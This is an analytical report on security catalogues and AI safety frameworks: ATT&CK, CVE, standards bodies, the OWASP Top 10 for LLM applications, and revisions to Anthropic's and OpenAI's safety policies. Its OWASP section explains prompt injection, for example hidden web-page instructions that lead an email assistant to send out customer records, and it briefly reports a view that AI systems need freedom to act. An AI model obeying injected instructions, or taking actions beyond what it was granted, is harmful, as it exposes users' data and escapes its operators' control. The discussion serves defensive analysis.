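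About 45% of respondents said their biggest challenge with ATT&CK was products that did not work together, and 43% had trouble matching their own records to its tactics and techniques. Adam Pennington, who leads ATT&CK at MITRE, said that people felt overwhelmed when they tried to assess themselves against 156 techniques at once. Around ATT&CK's tenth anniversary, he acknowledged in *Help Net Security* that it helped larger organisations and that MITRE was still working to make it more accessible to smaller ones.

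Ready-made tools cover only some of the attacks that organisations need to prepare for. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) identified 42 attack techniques that healthcare organisations should treat as most urgent. Only 12 had a rule in Sigma, a public format for sharing detection rules, and about 18 had a test in Atomic Red Team, a public library of small simulated attacks. A hospital would have to write or buy the missing rules and tests.

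### When coverage stands in for security

ATT&CK's numbered list of techniques makes it easy to calculate a coverage score. If a product has rules for 150 of 200 techniques, its maker can advertise 75% coverage. The score treats every technique as equally important, but attackers use some far more than others. *Investigating co-occurrences of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2022) found that only 44 of 188 techniques were used by at least 10% of the attackers on record. A product that detected only the other 144 would still score 77%.

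A rule may also catch only one version of a technique. An attacker who wants to learn about a network can run the Windows command ipconfig or get the same details through PowerShell. A rule that looks for ipconfig misses the PowerShell method, but the company can still mark the technique as covered. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) found this problem in MITRE's own product tests, where products' ability to detect the same technique varied widely between rounds. It concluded that techniques are too broad a unit for measuring detection.

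Comparisons between products have the same problem. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examined the detection rules of major commercial products and found that two products covering the same technique do not consistently detect the same real threats. *Blog Posts* from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research centre, report a similar result. In a case study of 144 Sigma rules, the ATT&CK labels did not show how deep or how good the detection was.

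Full coverage would be a poor goal even if the scores were accurate. Technicians routinely run ipconfig to fix network problems, and a company that raised an alert at every use would struggle to spot real attacks among the false alarms. Prevention has limits too. *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques* (2022) counted 53 techniques for which ATT&CK had no protective measure. One of them, looking up basic information about a computer, appeared in the records of 42% of attackers. Strom and colleagues themselves say that covering every technique is unrealistic and warn against using ATT&CK as a checklist.

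### Attacks that nobody reports

The inclusion rule makes ATT&CK more credible, but it also limits the catalogue to what defenders notice and choose to publish. A method of stealing data that nobody detects cannot appear in an incident report. Frequency counts have the same bias, so the 44 common techniques are those recorded most often, which may not be the ones attackers use most. Strom and colleagues note that there are fewer reports of persistent attacks on Mac and Linux computers than on Windows, but they do not claim that this reflects how safe each system is.

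ATT&CK had another gap because it concentrated at first on groups that break in to steal information. It had no tactic for attackers who want to destroy data or shut systems down until 2019, when MITRE added one called Impact. By then, ransomware and other destructive attacks had become a serious problem. Anyone who had measured their defences against the earlier list could have scored well without considering those attacks. Basing a catalogue on past incidents works best when the early ones are small enough to learn from, because the catalogue can then add the threat in time to help others.

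### One funder

In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run CVE was about to end. The US government, which paid for the programme, was cutting spending across many agencies. MITRE wrote that an interruption could weaken national vulnerability databases, security notices and the response to attacks, according to Tweakers' *Beheer van CVE-bugs komt in gevaar door verlopen contract met Mitre Corporation*. On the day the money was due to run out, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency responsible for the programme, announced an 11-month extension, as Engadget's *Database for cybersecurity vulnerabilities secures last-minute government funding* reported.

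CVE's popularity helped rescue it, because security specialists around the world protested. But these users had been getting the numbers free, and few had any reason to pay for something the US government already provided. A catalogue can therefore become essential to thousands of companies while its budget still depends on one office.

CISA later promised to keep funding MITRE after the 11 months, but ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa* reported that even CVE's board could not see the terms of the new contract. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described an amendment to the annual defence bill, planned in June 2026, that would write CISA's role into law. That summer, officials warned that rigid rules could make the programme less adaptable, according to *A key cybersecurity system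 is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A law could make it harder for CISA to abandon CVE, but it would not by itself bring in a second funder.

In September 2026 CISA published a plan to improve the CVE programme's governance and the quality of its records. CISA restated its commitment to the programme, though Starks notes that some specialists, worried by the agency's budget cuts, have asked whether another organisation should take over. The plan sets no deadlines. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck pointed out that CISA could already measure many of the plan's proposed signs of progress but does not publish the results.

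ATT&CK also depends on MITRE, which has set up an advisory council with members from outside the organisation and asked it for advice on the catalogue's content, its quality standards and how to sustain it long term.

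## What does community review establish, and who takes part?

MITRE's staff decide what enters ATT&CK, although outsiders can propose entries and give advice. Many other publishers share the drafting with a wider community, and some share the final decision too. A large and varied group should notice mistakes that a few authors would miss. Which mistakes it notices depends on what the publisher asks people to do and on who has the resources to take part.

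### Four review procedures

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the rules computers use to exchange data over the internet. Anyone can submit a draft and join the public mailing list of the working group that discusses it. The group's chair judges, without counting votes, whether the group has reached "rough consensus", which means that it has dealt with every serious objection, even if some objectors remain unhappy. Under the IETF's guidance, a hundred supporters do not outweigh five opponents who have found a technical fault that nobody can answer. A draft that reaches rough consensus goes to the whole IETF for comment, and a steering group of senior engineers then decides whether to publish it.

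A published text usually starts as a Proposed Standard. To become a full Internet Standard, it needs at least two independent implementations that work together, as well as wide and successful use. Suppose two teams separately write email programs from the same text. If one program rejects the other's messages, the text may be ambiguous, and its authors can look for the sentence that caused the problem. But such a test checks only whether the programs work together. Early email programs exchanged messages successfully but let anyone enter a false sender address, which fraudsters later exploited on a large scale.

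At ISO and IEC, countries vote on standards through their national standards bodies. A committee's members first vote on whether to start work on a proposed standard. Experts nominated by the national bodies then write a draft, and the committee comments on it until it is ready for a 12-week ballot of all the national bodies. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and votes against the draft without technical reasons do not count. For example, if 40 participating countries vote and nobody else does, a draft with 29 votes in favour and 11 against fails because, despite 72.5% support, the 27.5% against it exceeds the limit. A final ballot may follow before publication.

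National ballots can reveal requirements that conflict with a country's laws or that its industry cannot meet. However, drafters can often win over an objector by making a requirement vaguer, so a large majority may partly reflect how little the standard requires.

A standard that satisfies its voters may not suit every purpose. ISO/IEC 42001 passed its ballots, but the European Commission later ruled it unsuitable for meeting the AI Act's requirement on quality management. The Commission found that the standard and the Act differed fundamentally in the aims of their management systems and in what they meant by "risk". ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage risks to its own objectives well and still neglect a danger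 to other people.

NIST gathers views, publishes a draft for written comments and revises the text, sometimes more than once, as it did for the AI RMF. Anyone can comment without joining a committee, so a small hospital can point out that a recommendation needs a specialist it does not employ. NIST makes the final decision and does not have to follow the majority. This lets it act on one good comment over a hundred poor ones, but it can also reject a sound objection, and the commenter cannot block publication.

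OWASP's procedure is the least formal. Volunteers propose risks for the LLM list, vote on which matter most, and comment on the entries. Many of them build or test AI applications, so they can report a new attack soon after it appears, but they are less likely to notice problems outside their own work.

| Procedure | Who decides | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Chairs and a steering group | Ambiguous or unworkable instructions | Harm that occurs while products work together |
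| ISO and IEC | National bodies, by ballot | Conflicts with national laws and practices | Requirements too weak for anyone to oppose |
| NIST | NIST, after public comment | Practical problems unknown to its staff | Problems that nobody raises or that NIST dismisses |
| OWASP | Volunteers and project leaders | New or outdated security risks | Risks outside the volunteers' daily work |

Although none of these procedures requires proof that a text reduces harm, an AI safety standard could borrow the IETF's use of independent implementations. Two teams could apply the same test instructions to the same model. If one team reported that the model refused 95% of dangerous requests and the other reported 60%, the instructions would probably leave too much to the tester's judgment. Even if the results matched, the test could cover the wrong dangers.

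### The OWASP list from 2023 to 2026

Steve Wilson founded the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became popular. Nearly 500 people joined the first group, and about 125 of them contributed actively. They wrote up 43 possible threats and voted in several rounds until ten remained. Wilson told the security company ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical at the time. ATT&CK's inclusion rule, which normally requires observed use in an attack, would have excluded most of them.

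Prompt injection has ranked first in every edition. In this attack, text that a model reads changes its behaviour in a way the developer did not intend. For example, a web page may contain hidden instructions for an AI assistant. In 2023 the contributors thought prompt injection was comparable to SQL injection, which careful programming can largely prevent. Wilson now thinks they were wrong and that prompt injection is unavoidable. The voters held the same mistaken belief, so more votes would not have exposed it.

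The second edition, labelled 2025, came out in November 2024. OWASP (2024) described developing it through brainstorming, voting and feedback from professionals. One new entry covered the leakage of system prompts, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. Many developers had assumed that users could not extract these instructions, until incidents showed that they could. Another new entry covered weaknesses in how applications search stored documents for material to give the model. OWASP also widened an entry on overloading a model to include unexpected costs, and renamed it "unbounded consumption".

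| Risk, under its 2026 name | Rank in 2023 | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | Not listed | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not listed | 8 | 9 |
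| Improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |

The names cover slightly different risks in each edition. The misinformation entry, for example, was called "overreliance" in 2023 and focused on users who trusted a model too much. In 2026 OWASP created no new categories and placed newer attacks in existing ones. It classified instructions hidden in images or audio as prompt injection.

A lower rank also does not mean a risk has shrunk. Improper output handling, where an application passes a model's output to other software without checking it, fell to tenth even though OWASP widened the entry. Advait Patel, a security engineer whom ReversingLabs interviewed, attributed the fall to the greater urgency of the risks above it.

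OWASP handled the release less carefully. In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, the Taiwanese blogger Eric (2026) found that the download page gave the date as 3 August and the cover gave it as 4 August. On 12 August, the project's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest.

### Votes against incidents

Before 2026, OWASP ranked the risks by practitioners' judgement alone. For the new edition, it also gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for automatic classifiers to sort them by risk. The practitioners' vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incident records for 25%. OWASP's press release mentions only "thousands of real-world incidents" and omits the weights. Wilson gave ReversingLabs the counts. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's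 article that quotes the list at length, reports the same counts as well as the weights.

Help Net Security reports that the project leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of people who work on these systems. That concern is reasonable, but the weights can determine which risk ranks first. Suppose risk A scores 1.0 on votes and 0.1 on incidents, while risk B scores 0.6 on votes and 1.0 on incidents. With a 75/25 split, A ranks first with 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775, while B gets 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.70.

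| Weight of votes | Risk A | Risk B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.60 | A |
| 75% | 0.775 | 0.70 | A |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.80 | B |
| 0% | 0.10 | 1.00 | B |

The two tie when votes carry about 69% of the weight, and B leads at any lower weight. A committee that gave votes 65% instead of 75% would have ranked B first with the same votes and incidents.

With votes weighted at 75% and incidents at 25%, incident data can do little to displace a clear favourite. A risk with a full vote score and no recorded incidents still gets 0.75. A rival with a full incident score needs more than two-thirds of the full vote score to overtake it. OWASP may calculate its scores differently, so these figures are only illustrative. But if prompt injection led the vote by a wide margin, the incident data probably could not have moved it from first place.

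Misinformation's rise of two places shows how the incident record can change a risk's ranking, since this risk had the widest gap between votes and incidents. Voters whose work focuses on attackers may underrate misinformation because it can happen without an attacker. In Invicti's example, an AI system reviewing a company's code reports a serious flaw that does not exist, and an engineer loses three hours as a result.

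Sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency ranked similarly in the votes and the incidents. This makes their rankings more believable, but the two sources are not fully independent because practitioners read about many of the same incidents before they vote.

A vote also does not show why people disagree. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he doubted excessive agency should rank so high. He argued that an AI system needs freedom to act in order to find and repair its own security faults. An IETF chair would have to make sure that the group had considered this argument, but a poll would record it only as a lower score.

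OWASP's older Top 10 for web applications relies more on data. OWASP chooses most of the entries using data on more than 2.8 million applications, and the other two using a survey of practitioners. Testing many applications can show what share of them have a given flaw, even if nobody has exploited it. A count of incidents cannot show this share without the number of applications in use, and unless incidents are weighted by severity, a minor error counts as much as a disaster.

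### Does defence explain the missing attacks?

Prompt injection would not have made the 2026 list on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to block the attack that few successful cases reach a public database. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the low count is not a reason to drop those defenses.

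Other causes could produce the same count. Attackers may prefer easier methods, and companies may fail to notice an injection or decide not to report it. Analysts may classify the same incident differently. If hidden instructions make an email assistant send out customer records, one analyst might file the case under prompt injection and another under sensitive information disclosure. Vulnerability databases also tend to record a flaw once, however many times attackers use it.

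Incident counts alone can't test the defense effect, because the explanation fits both high and low counts. Many incidents would suggest that prompt injection is dangerous, and few would suggest that teams are defending against it well. Testing the explanation requires measuring defenses separately from incidents.

Researchers could compare two groups of 1,000 similar applications, one with strong defences and one with weak defences. If the first group suffers 5 successful injections in a year and the second suffers 200, defence probably explains much of the difference. If the second suffers only 6, something else is keeping the numbers down. The researchers would need to inspect the applications' own records, because a careful company may also be better at detecting and reporting attacks. They could also put unprotected decoy applications online. If attackers rarely tried to inject instructions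 into them, lack of interest would explain the low numbers better than defence.

The evidence is mixed. Wilson says that attackers are improving their methods faster than models are learning to detect them, so better models are unlikely to explain the low count, but defences around the model might. For example, if an assistant has no permission to send email, an attacker can fool it without getting any data out, and the incident may go unrecorded. Yet Invicti describes injection through images, audio and video as mostly undefended. If defence were the main reason for the low count, successful attacks of this kind should become common as more applications accept such inputs.

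A better argument for keeping prompt injection near the top rests on how models handle input rather than on incident counts. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo points out that a model receives instructions and data through the same channel and has no dependable way to separate them. An engineer can check that claim against a system's design, and it explains why the attack remains possible even where it is rare. It does not show that prompt injection causes more harm than the other nine risks, so readers still have to rely on the voters for that part of the ranking.

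### Time, money and sponsors

Anyone can join OWASP's project for free. It had more than 5,500 members in November 2024, and OWASP counted over 30,000 on LinkedIn by September 2026. The LinkedIn figure is better evidence of interest than of review, because joining a LinkedIn group takes one click and only hundreds of people contributed to the 2026 list.

Companies pay for some of the work through a sponsorship programme that OWASP launched for the project in November 2024, saying that it could provide only limited resources itself. OWASP told potential sponsors that their support would improve their reputation and give them insight into the industry. The first 11 sponsors included HiddenLayer, Lakera and Prompt Security, all of which sold protection for AI systems, and four more companies joined in 2026. The list ranks prompt injection first, which benefits companies that sell filters against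 it. Wilson is also an executive at the security company Exabeam.

Contributors had already put prompt injection first in 2023, before the programme existed, which is evidence against the idea that sponsors bought this result. But employees of security companies could vote then too, and people often think the problem they work on is especially important. OWASP could test for this bias by publishing the votes by type of employer. If staff at security vendors ranked the risks in the same order as staff at banks and hospitals, commercial interest would probably explain little of the result.

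Formal standards bodies require more time. An expert who spent half a day a week on a standard for two years would give it about 50 working days, not counting travel. Some national bodies also charge a fee. A charity with three employees would struggle to spare one expert, while a large company can spare several. A company with offices in many countries can also place employees on several national committees, each with its own vote.

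### The European Ombudsman's inquiry

Unequal participation matters more when a voluntary standard gains legal effect, as European standards can through the presumption of conformity. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the harmonised standards the European Commission requested to support the AI Act.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that a few large companies dominated this work. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committees' minutes and working documents, make consultants disclose their clients, and improve the balance of interests. In September 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensured transparency, inclusiveness and accountability.

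The Commission replied that it had no official statistics on whom the experts represented. CEN-CENELEC's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person. According to the Commission, a questionnaire that JTC 21 sent its experts in March 2025 showed that more than half of them were from civil society organisations, public authorities or academia, or were independent.

This does not settle the complaint. The Commission's summary gives no response rate, and companies' experts may have been less likely to answer. Some "independents" could also be consultants with corporate clients, which is why the complaint asked for the clients' names. A count of experts also does not show how much each person contributed. Someone whose employer pays for a day's work every week can write more of the text than someone who attends an occasional meeting.

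The Commission also defended the strong role of industry, arguing that companies are the main users of these standards and have much of the technical knowledge needed to write them. Both points are true, but companies still have a conflict of interest when they help write the tests for their own products.

Outsiders need more than a list of members to distinguish expertise from capture, in which companies gain control over the rules meant to restrain them. They could compare successive drafts to see which requirements became weaker, and read who objected and why. CEN-CENELEC's rules make this difficult. Working documents should not circulate outside the cooperating bodies, and participants may not reveal who said what without consent unless it is recorded in official minutes. The Commission argued that drafts are not part of EU law before it cites the finished standard in the EU's Official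 Journal, and that publishing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. It also noted that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. Commenters can read the draft at that stage, but not the discussion that led to it.

The Commission's review offers some protection. Seven of its officials were registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the committee's draft standards and found several problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were. The reviewers did not need the committee's agreement, so they could object to a compromise that all its members had accepted. But they can check a text against the AI Act more easily than discover which alternatives the committee rejected.

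### Paying people to take part, and asking them earlier

The EU also pays some groups to take part. It gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental group ECOS, and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, received €1.65 million. These sums cover all the groups' work on European standards, not just AI.

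The funding has let some of these groups lead work as well as attend meetings. ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group, and the trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness. Small Business Standards leads the working group on standards for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. But small firms also have to pay for compliance, so their interests can differ from those of the people AI systems affect. ECOS seems to follow the AI work without joining much of the technical discussion. The Commission acknowledges that long, costly procedures and a shortage of skills in standards work still make it difficult for these groups to participate.

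NIST tries to get input from more people before formal standards work begins. In its "zero drafts" project, which started in 2025, it collects public comments on topics such as documenting AI models and datasets. It then writes a preliminary text and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. This lets people influence the text through short written comments, even if they cannot attend two years of meetings.

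The standards body can still rewrite the draft, and the people who attend its meetings will decide the final wording, so small organisations gain more influence over the beginning of the process than the end. But anyone who buys the finished standard can compare it with NIST's published drafts to see which requirements the committee removed or weakened, and ask its members to explain.

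## How can a framework be revised without losing credibility?

Comparing texts is just as useful after a document comes out, because its publisher will usually keep changing it. A list of attacks needs updating, or it will soon omit the ones people are using. But if the publisher changes it without notice, a customer, a supplier and an auditor can end up working from different texts with the same name.

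### What versioning has to do

A version number identifies one exact text. Writing "PCI DSS 4.0.1" in a contract instead of just "PCI DSS" can prevent a later dispute about which edition the two sides meant. A change log lists what the publisher changed in each version. Deprecating an entry means telling users to stop relying on it, usually while leaving it available to read. A transition period is when the publisher accepts both the old and new versions. A new version is backward compatible if whatever people built for the old one, such as software or a set of labels, still works.

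ATT&CK has all of these except a formal transition period. According to its *Version History*, MITRE has released a new major version every April and October since 2021 and keeps old versions online, so readers can look up what a label meant when it was used. Each release comes with one change log for people and another for software. MITRE calls an entry "revoked" if another entry replaces it and "deprecated" if nothing does. Deprecation can be temporary. In October 2026, MITRE restored a mobile technique that had last appeared in version 11, from 2022.

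MITRE's *Versioning Philosophy* explains why ATT&CK's data files have separate version numbers for the general data format, MITRE's additions to that format, and the content of each entry. With separate numbers, programmers can tell whether their software can still read a file, and analysts can tell whether the description of an attack has changed. When MITRE introduced a new way to describe detection, it deprecated the old way but left it working, and planned to remove it at the next major change of format. MITRE acknowledges that several numbers confuse people who expect one.

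### How four documents moved their users

| New version | Released | End of the old version | What makes users move |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 4.0 | 31 March 2022 | 31 March 2024 | Contracts with banks |
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | 25 October 2022 | 31 October 2025 | Loss of the certificate |
| CVSS 4.0 | 1 November 2023 | No common cut-off | Each user's own choice |
| ATT&CK v19 | 28 April 2026 | The day before, though copies stay online | Products that load the new labels |

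For two years, the card industry let assessors check shops against either PCI DSS 3.2.1 or 4.0, according to BDO's *PCI DSS Version 4.0 Implementation Timeline*. Version 4.0 added 64 requirements, but 51 of them became mandatory only on 31 March 2025, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Now is the Time for Organizations to Adopt the Future-Dated Requirements*. Shops therefore had three years to prepare for most of the new work. The Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Part 3* (2023) explains that existing results also stayed valid for their normal period after the old version was retired. For example, a one-year result from February 2024 remained valid until February 2025, almost a year after the Council had stopped supporting the old version.

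ISO/IEC 27001, the management-system standard for information security, had a three-year transition to its 2022 edition. The International Accreditation Forum bound the certifiers it covers to that period (IAF, 2023). NSAI, Ireland's standards body, said in its *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Transition Policy* that certificates to the old edition would expire after 31 October 2025. A company that missed the date needed a full audit to become certified again. Some companies evidently left it late, because the certifier SGS was still inviting them to get in touch on 24 September, five weeks before the deadline (*Last chance to transition to ISO/IEC 27001:2022*, 2025).

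Nobody can impose such a deadline for CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. Nearly three years after the release of version 4.0, NIST still said that analysts for its National Vulnerability Database scored new flaws under version 3.1, from 2019. The database can also display version 4.0 scores, according to NIST's *NVD CVSS v4.0 Official Support*. Kaspersky's *All about CVSS* describes many software makers and vulnerability registries as in no hurry to switch.

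*CVSS v4 vs v3*, by the security vendor Root Evidence, attributes the slow adoption of version 4.0 to the way companies built their products. The old scores are part of databases, screens and calculations, and customers have written their own software to read them. Changing the scale means changing all of these, and a vendor cannot make its customers update their software. Delay also causes problems. *CVSS 4.0 support*, a work item at the software-development platform GitLab, describes flaws that had only a version 4.0 score and appeared with their severity marked "Unknown". A supplier can avoid this by publishing both scores, but its customers then have less reason to stop using the old one.

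### The price of keeping up

If each new version of a document takes a company 30 working days to adopt, ATT&CK's two versions a year would take 60 days a year. ISO/IEC 27001 went nine years without a new edition after 2013, and at that pace the same work would average just over three days a year. But a document revised that rarely would be a poor guide to attacks on chatbots, many of which nobody had thought of nine years ago.

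Some revisions are far more disruptive than others. According to Inside Cybersecurity's *New threat detection taxonomy in ATT&CK framework*, MITRE's Adam Pennington called the detection changes in ATT&CK version 18, of October 2025, the biggest to the framework's defensive side since 2020 "in terms of breaking things". Version 19 brought another disruptive change six months later.

Revision also makes trends harder to follow. VulnCheck's *CVSS severity* compared the severity of flaws from year to year, using the newest available CVSS version for each flaw. If the share of critical flaws rises in such a comparison, the flaws may have become worse, or more of them may have scores from the newer version. A researcher could separate the two explanations by scoring one sample of flaws under both versions.

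A publisher can make revisions less disruptive by putting the parts that change quickly in a separate document. An AI safety standard could require a developer to test whether its model gives dangerous chemical advice before every release, and leave the test questions to an annex that the publisher updates every few months to suit new models. The requirement itself would stay the same. However, results from different years would be comparable only if the publisher kept some questions in every edition.

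### What happens when a category splits

Until April 2026, ATT&CK had one tactic, Defense Evasion (TA0005), for both hiding from security software and switching it off. Version 19 split it into Stealth, which covers hiding and kept the number TA0005, and Defense Impairment (TA0112), which covers switching off defences, as Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains.

A company might have two detection rules, both labelled TA0005. One raises an alert when a malicious program disguises itself as part of Windows, and the other when somebody disables the antivirus software. Managers see a monthly count of TA0005 alerts. In May the company updates its labels, but the attackers' behaviour is the same as in March.

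| Month | Alerts under TA0005 | Alerts under TA0112 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, version 18 | 100 | Not in use | 100 |
| May, version 19 | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The managers see a 40% fall in evasion, although only the labels have changed. If the company keeps its old labels instead, its chart shows no protection against Defense Impairment, even though the antivirus rule works as well as before.

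D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* warned that a search for TA0005 would still return results, but for a narrower set of behaviours. If MITRE had retired the number, the search would have returned nothing and somebody would probably have investigated. Keeping the number preserved backward compatibility for software but could mislead the people who read its results. MITRE did explain the split on its blog a month in advance and published guidance on the transition.

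Merging two categories is easier to handle than splitting one. In the same release, MITRE replaced two entries in its industrial catalogue, Module Firmware and System Firmware, with sub-techniques of a single entry called Modify Firmware. Because each old entry has one named successor, a program can relabel every rule automatically. After a split, someone has to read each rule and decide where it belongs.

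### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

MITRE gains little by deleting an attack from its catalogue. An AI developer that deletes a requirement from its own frontier safety framework may save money or release a model sooner, so outsiders have more reason to check its revisions than MITRE's.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, which set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included this pledge, though a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed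 the same threshold without equivalent ones.

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lets readers trace the changes between versions. The last column is a judgement about what each change requires of the company.

| Version and date | Change | Effect on Anthropic's duties |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six | Looser |
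| 2.0, October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research | Tighter |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped the commitment to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Looser |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Replaced the pause pledge with conditional ones and required regular Risk Reports | Looser on stopping, tighter on disclosure |
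| 3.2, April 2026 | Let a trust within Anthropic's governance approve the choice of outside reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Guaranteed the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | Looser |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was a complete rewrite. It separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that the company does not treat as binding.

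Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for its decision in its announcement. Its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build alone, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company also told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

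Anthropic also argued in the policy that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the developer that stopped will lose its ability to do safety research. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that safety promises from any AI company are worthless. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy would change as they learned more, but never that it depended on other companies adopting one. The commenter considered the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one a massive change. The footnote about careless rivals weakens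 the claim that the old policy was unconditional, but version 3.0 made a narrow exception the normal rule.

Anthropic's reasons support some of its changes better than others. An ambiguous threshold is a good reason to rewrite the threshold or its test, but it does not explain why the pledge to stop should be dropped too. The difficulty of building the safeguards does not explain this either, because the pledge was meant for cases where the safeguards were not ready. Only the collective action argument bears directly on the pledge, and it depends on a prediction about how rivals would behave.

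Anthropic has since delayed a model without being bound by the pledge. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to strengthen safety and security (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). He said that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay counts against the view that nothing would hold Anthropic back under version 3.0. But the company chose whether to delay and for how long, and nobody outside could have relied on it beforehand. Amodei also called for a law that would let regulators block training and releases.

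### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. In the second version, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and left it to its other policies. The new version also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

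With these conditions, outsiders would at least know when OpenAI had used the clause, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them. If several developers adopted similar clauses, each could also cite the weakest competitor as a reason to relax, and the others could then cite the developer that had just relaxed.

### Telling a correction from a weakening

An outsider can compare what the old and new texts require by applying both to the same case. Suppose Anthropic has a model that could cause a catastrophe and its safeguards are inadequate. Assume also that the model is "highly capable", because version 3.4's delay commitments cover only such models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

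| Situation | Must Anthropic delay under version 2.2? | Must it delay under version 3.4? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a clear lead over every competitor | Yes | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has no lead, and all relevant competitors have strong safety measures | Yes | Yes, until it matches them |
| It has no lead, and one relevant competitor is careless | Yes, unless it uses the exception in the footnote | No |

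The last situation matters most, because one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the duty. For a model below the "highly capable" level, version 3.4 requires no delay in any of the three situations. By this test, version 3.0 weakened the pledge. A company may have good reasons to weaken a commitment, but it would be wrong to call the change a clarification.

Smaller changes can be harder to classify. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished a round of evaluations three days past its three-month limit (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic said the extra days had allowed better testing, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. That was much more than the delay required, since a week's grace would have covered it, though the policy still required a new assessment whenever the effective computing power behind a model grew fourfold. Anthropic disclosed both the late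 evaluation and the new limit, so readers could judge the change.

The timing of version 2.2 also invites suspicion. In May 2025, the month it first activated the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It explained that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past a model's restrictions, and that a few insiders who might steal the model added little to that danger. A security specialist could evaluate that argument, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had published it well before the requirement took effect.

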